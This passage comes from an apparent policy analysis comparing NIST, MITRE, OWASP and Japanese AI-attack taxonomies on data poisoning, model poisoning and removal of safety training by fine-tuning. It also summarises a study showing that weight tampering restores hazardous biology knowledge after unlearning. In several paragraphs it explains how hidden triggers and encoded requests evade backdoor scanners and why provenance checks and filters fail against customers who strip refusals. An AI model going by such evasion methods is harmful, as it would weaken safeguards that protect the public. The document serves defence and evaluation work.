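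NIST and MITRE are therefore right to leave accidents out of their classes of attack. But when NIST cites Qi and colleagues on deliberate removal of safeguards, it should probably add that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken them, though less severely, because readers who offer fine-tuning need to know both. OWASP has more freedom to include accidents because its lists cover risks, and an application is at risk whether or not someone meant to damage it. However, its 2025 poisoning entry defines the problem as manipulated data, so it does not cover fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset such as Alpaca.

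Accidental damage would fit better in a catalogue of weaknesses, such as MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, than in a catalogue of attacks. The weakness is that further training can undo a model's safety training. An entry for it would cover both an attacker who exploits it and a careful customer who triggers it by accident, regardless of intent.

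## Whether the classification changes defences and testing

A catalogue entry helps defenders only if it leads to action they can take. One view is that untidy, overlapping lists do little harm, because developers can combine them to find both the threat and its remedy. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* comes close to this view when it observes that ATLAS does not prescribe controls, so organisations must use it alongside broader frameworks. The opposing view is that nobody will defend against, test for or take responsibility for an attack that has no clear entry. Kiribuchi and colleagues lean this way, warning that NIST's overlaps can make its taxonomy less useful to practitioners.

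Safeguard removal by fine-tuning is a good case for comparing the two views. NIST names it but does not assign it a number, MITRE spreads it over several entries, and OWASP's 2025 list has no entry that covers people removing safeguards for their own use.

### The remedies for each attack

| Attack | NIST taxonomy, 2025 | OWASP Top 10, 2025 | Kiribuchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Clean the data; train in ways that limit the effect of bad examples; search the finished model for triggers | Track and vet data; keep versions of datasets; monitor training | Validate data; flag anomalies; train for robustness |
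| Model poisoning | Exclude suspicious updates in federated learning; scan and inspect supplied models; treat them as untrusted | Hashes and signatures, under the supply-chain entry | Secure, traceable versions of models and other files |
| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | None specific to it | None | Control access to fine-tuning; monitor the model's behaviour |

NIST's advice is most detailed for the attacks that researchers have studied longest. For backdoors, Vassilev and colleagues describe tools that reconstruct the likely trigger, and others that train a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which can require training thousands of example models first. They also describe the limits of these tools, most of which were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger. They call the design of models that are robust to supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

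The last row gives some support to the view that giving an attack its own entry prompts someone to write down a defence. Kiribuchi and colleagues made adversarial fine-tuning one of their eleven types, so they had to write something about defending against it. NIST gave the attack no section, so it had no obvious place for such advice. But the Japanese guide's advice is a single sentence, and both measures in it depend on a company that runs the fine-tuning service. Neither helps with open-weight models, although the guide also cites research on removing safeguards from those.

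### When the attacker does the fine-tuning

Most defences against poisoning assume that the person training the model wants a sound one, and they fail in different ways when that person is the attacker.

Provenance checks establish where data or a model came from and whether anyone altered it in transit. If a customer writes harmful examples and uploads them to a fine-tuning API, the check will correctly show that they came from the customer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can verify its hash to confirm that it is genuine, then train away its refusals.

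Data filtering is more promising for a company that offers fine-tuning, because the company can read the examples. But Vassilev and colleagues explain that many filters work because poisoned examples usually differ from the ones the attacker does not control. When one customer has written the whole dataset, it contains no trustworthy examples for comparison.

Some training methods have the same weakness. In one family of defences, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. If an outsider's examples end up in two of five parts, the three clean models can outvote the two poisoned ones. But if a customer has filled all five parts with examples of compliance, all five models are likely to comply.

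A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could adapt the defence that Nelson and colleagues built for spam filters, which discards any training email that makes the filter less accurate. The company would measure how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Retraining a large model for each example would be too expensive, but the company could test each customer's finished model once. This would catch a customer who had simply removed the refusals or had weakened them by accident.

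It would not catch customers who hide the change behind a private trigger or code, as Qi et al. and Halawi et al. did. Backdoor scanning becomes relevant again in these cases because the customer is deceiving the company. Scanners that look for one fixed pattern would probably struggle with Halawi et al.'s method, which encodes the whole request. A model that has openly lost its refusals has no trigger for a scanner to find.

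None of this helps with a downloaded model. The developer has to limit what the model can do or make it harder to alter before releasing the weights, or decide not to release them.

### NIST's separate guidance on misuse

NIST does give advice of this kind in a different document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The US AI Safety Institute wrote it for companies whose models could help someone threaten public safety or national security. The second draft came out in January 2025, two months before the new edition of the taxonomy. According to NIST, it takes account of comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft.

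The draft covers fine-tuning attacks at several points. It suggests that developers:

- train models in ways that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove safeguards;
- consider when to allow fine-tuning through an API, since customers could use it to reduce refusals;
- offer a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights;
- work with the sites that host models to deal with versions intended for misuse.

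It also advises developers to fine-tune their own models during testing to find out how capable they could become. Teams testing the safeguards should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to direct control of the model's code and parameters. If the testers have less time or money than a real attacker, the developer should allow for the difference.

The draft also addresses who is responsible, listing steps for eight groups besides the original developer, including cloud companies, hosting platforms, outside evaluators and government agencies. A hosting platform, for example, can set terms of service and monitor for misuse. Unlike the attack taxonomies, the draft gives somebody a reason to act when a person uploads a model that does not refuse harmful requests.

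NIST produced usable advice on safeguard removal without a taxonomy entry for it, which is the best evidence for the pragmatic view. It could do this because it started from how people might misuse a model. However, the advice is voluntary and covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so many small open-weight models fall outside it.

The guidance is also hard to find from the taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues cite its first draft in their closing discussion of risk management, far from the line that introduces fine-tuning circumvention. The seven objectives that make up the main guidance don't mention any of the three attack taxonomies, and instead refer developers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its general guides on cybersecurity and risk assessment.

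The two NIST documents also define "misuse" differently. The draft defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, while the taxonomy's misuse enablement requires only that someone circumvent a restriction. A developer who counted incidents using both documents would get different totals.

### Links between the catalogues

Readers need cross-references to use overlapping lists together. Some exist, but most concern attacks other than fine-tuning and model tampering. OWASP's poisoning entry refers readers to ATLAS's case study on the chatbot Tay. NIST cites ATLAS on the poisoning of VirusTotal. MITRE cites OWASP's 2025 list in an ATLAS entry on queries that waste computing power. The ATLAS entry for Poison AI Model has no references.

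MITRE largely separates defences from attacks. The technique entries in ATLAS describe what an adversary does, and a separate part of the catalogue lists mitigations. MITRE's D3FEND catalogue connects attacks and defences through "artifacts", the digital objects they act on. If an attack alters a type of file and a defence checks that type of file, D3FEND can identify the defence as relevant.

In August 2026, D3FEND's page for AML.T0018 listed no artifacts from which to infer defences. A security team that follows MITRE's link from the ATLAS technique to D3FEND will therefore find no defences, although hashing a model file is an obvious candidate for some kinds of tampering. The team also cannot look for defences through ATT&CK, because AML.T0018, unlike many ATLAS techniques, has no counterpart there.

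*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) maps OWASP's ten risks to MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, which has much finer technical definitions. The mapping could help a developer trace a general concern to a specific fault. It uses OWASP's 2025 edition, although the 2026 edition came out a month before the paper. More importantly, because the mapping starts from OWASP's list, it cannot cover safeguard removal, which is not on that list.

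### Attempts to measure coverage

Two tables in the Japanese guide match its types of attack to NIST's and ATLAS's identifiers, giving a rough count of how much each framework covers. Of the eleven types that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe, they found nine in NIST's taxonomy and eight in ATLAS. Adversarial fine-tuning is the only type they found in neither. Correcting for NIST's unnumbered entry and ATLAS's current wording on jailbreaks would raise the totals to ten for NIST and nine for ATLAS.

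These totals depend on how accurately the guide matches attacks to entries. It pairs Rowhammer with NIST's entry for model extraction, the theft of information about a model. That fits attacks that use Rowhammer to read weights, but other attacks use it to make a model malfunction. Counting Rowhammer as covered therefore overstates NIST's coverage. The matches are also one team's judgement, and another team might well have made different ones. Measuring agreement would require several people to classify the same attacks independently.

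*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) measures which defences protect against which of OWASP's ten risks. Following the principle behind MITRE's tests of security products, it holds the attacks constant, changes the defence and records what happens. The experiment runs 17 test attacks against four software set-ups. Spread over ten risks, that would average fewer than two attacks per risk, so a single result could change a risk's score considerably. As a future step, the paper proposes replacing raw counts with a score that reflects this uncertainty.

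The targets are simple stand-ins for language models, and the defences operate on the messages that pass between programs. This makes the method easy to repeat and independent of any one model. However, the experiment has no weights to alter, so it cannot show whether an application would withstand a weight-level attack. The paper also does not examine whether OWASP's list is complete, so a product could score well on every listed risk and still have no defence against an attack that the list omits.

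### Tampering as a separate kind of test

The strongest case for giving weight-level attacks their own category comes from testing. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers who only write prompts can establish only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave, because they can't try every prompt and one they missed may produce something worse. The paper proposes also testing models by changing their weights or activations (the values a network computes while processing an input), to add a safety margin like the one engineers use when they design buildings to bear several times the expected load.

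Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, with eight unlearning methods, each meant to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved the model at eight points in each training run and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five used only inputs, and six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or altering its activations.

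An unlearning method can succeed trivially by ruining the model, so they scored each one on both counts:

score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) / (original biology score − score from guessing)

The best method, representation rerouting, cut accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 0.70 to 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. General ability fell by only 0.01. The method therefore scores (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96, where 1 would be perfect.

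The table gives the share of biology questions that selected models answered correctly.

| Unlearning method | Score | Before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
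| Tamper attack resistance | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only inputs would have concluded that representation rerouting had almost eliminated the knowledge, but tampering recovered nearly all of it. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 updates to the weights and 128 examples, and a single update raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. With so few examples, fine-tuning on biology papers more likely recovered existing knowledge than taught it afresh.

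Only tamper attack resistance held up, and it had damaged the model so badly that the model's writing was often not fluent. The draft guidance on misuse recommends training that resists the removal of safeguards, but at the time, none of the methods that Che and colleagues tested offered both resistance and a useful model.

Tampering attacks also gave information about attacks that involve no tampering. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an input attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result of any input attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. A company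 that never releases its weights or offers fine-tuning therefore has some reason to test its models with tampering attacks too.

The evidence is limited because all 65 models derive from one model that is too small for the draft guidance on misuse to cover. Most are also successive versions of one another, so they are not independent cases. The team repeated the experiment on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that tampering defeated all the safety training. But nine models were too few to establish whether tampering predicted the success of input attacks.

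Tampering attacks also vary, so one tampering test cannot replace the others. Fine-tuning on harmless text and removing weights gave results similar to those of some prompt attacks, while the two kinds of fine-tuning on harmful or biological material gave results that differed even from each other.

Developers have not always run such tests, even when the need was clear. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, although anyone could download and alter both models. Meta released them before NIST named fine-tuning circumvention, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a NIST entry for the attack would have changed Meta's testing plans. The draft guidance recommends that developers publish their test methods and results, and suggests aligning these reports with public safety commitments, such as those that companies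 made in Seoul. It does not suggest using identifiers from any attack taxonomy, so even if a developer follows it closely, readers may still have to work out which known attacks the tests covered.

NIST's list of attacker capabilities may be the most useful part of its taxonomy for planning tests. If an attacker can only query the model, testers need to test it with prompts. If the attacker can control the model, they also need to test tampering. They can choose these tests without deciding whether the attack is poisoning or misuse, or whether a framework has given it a number.
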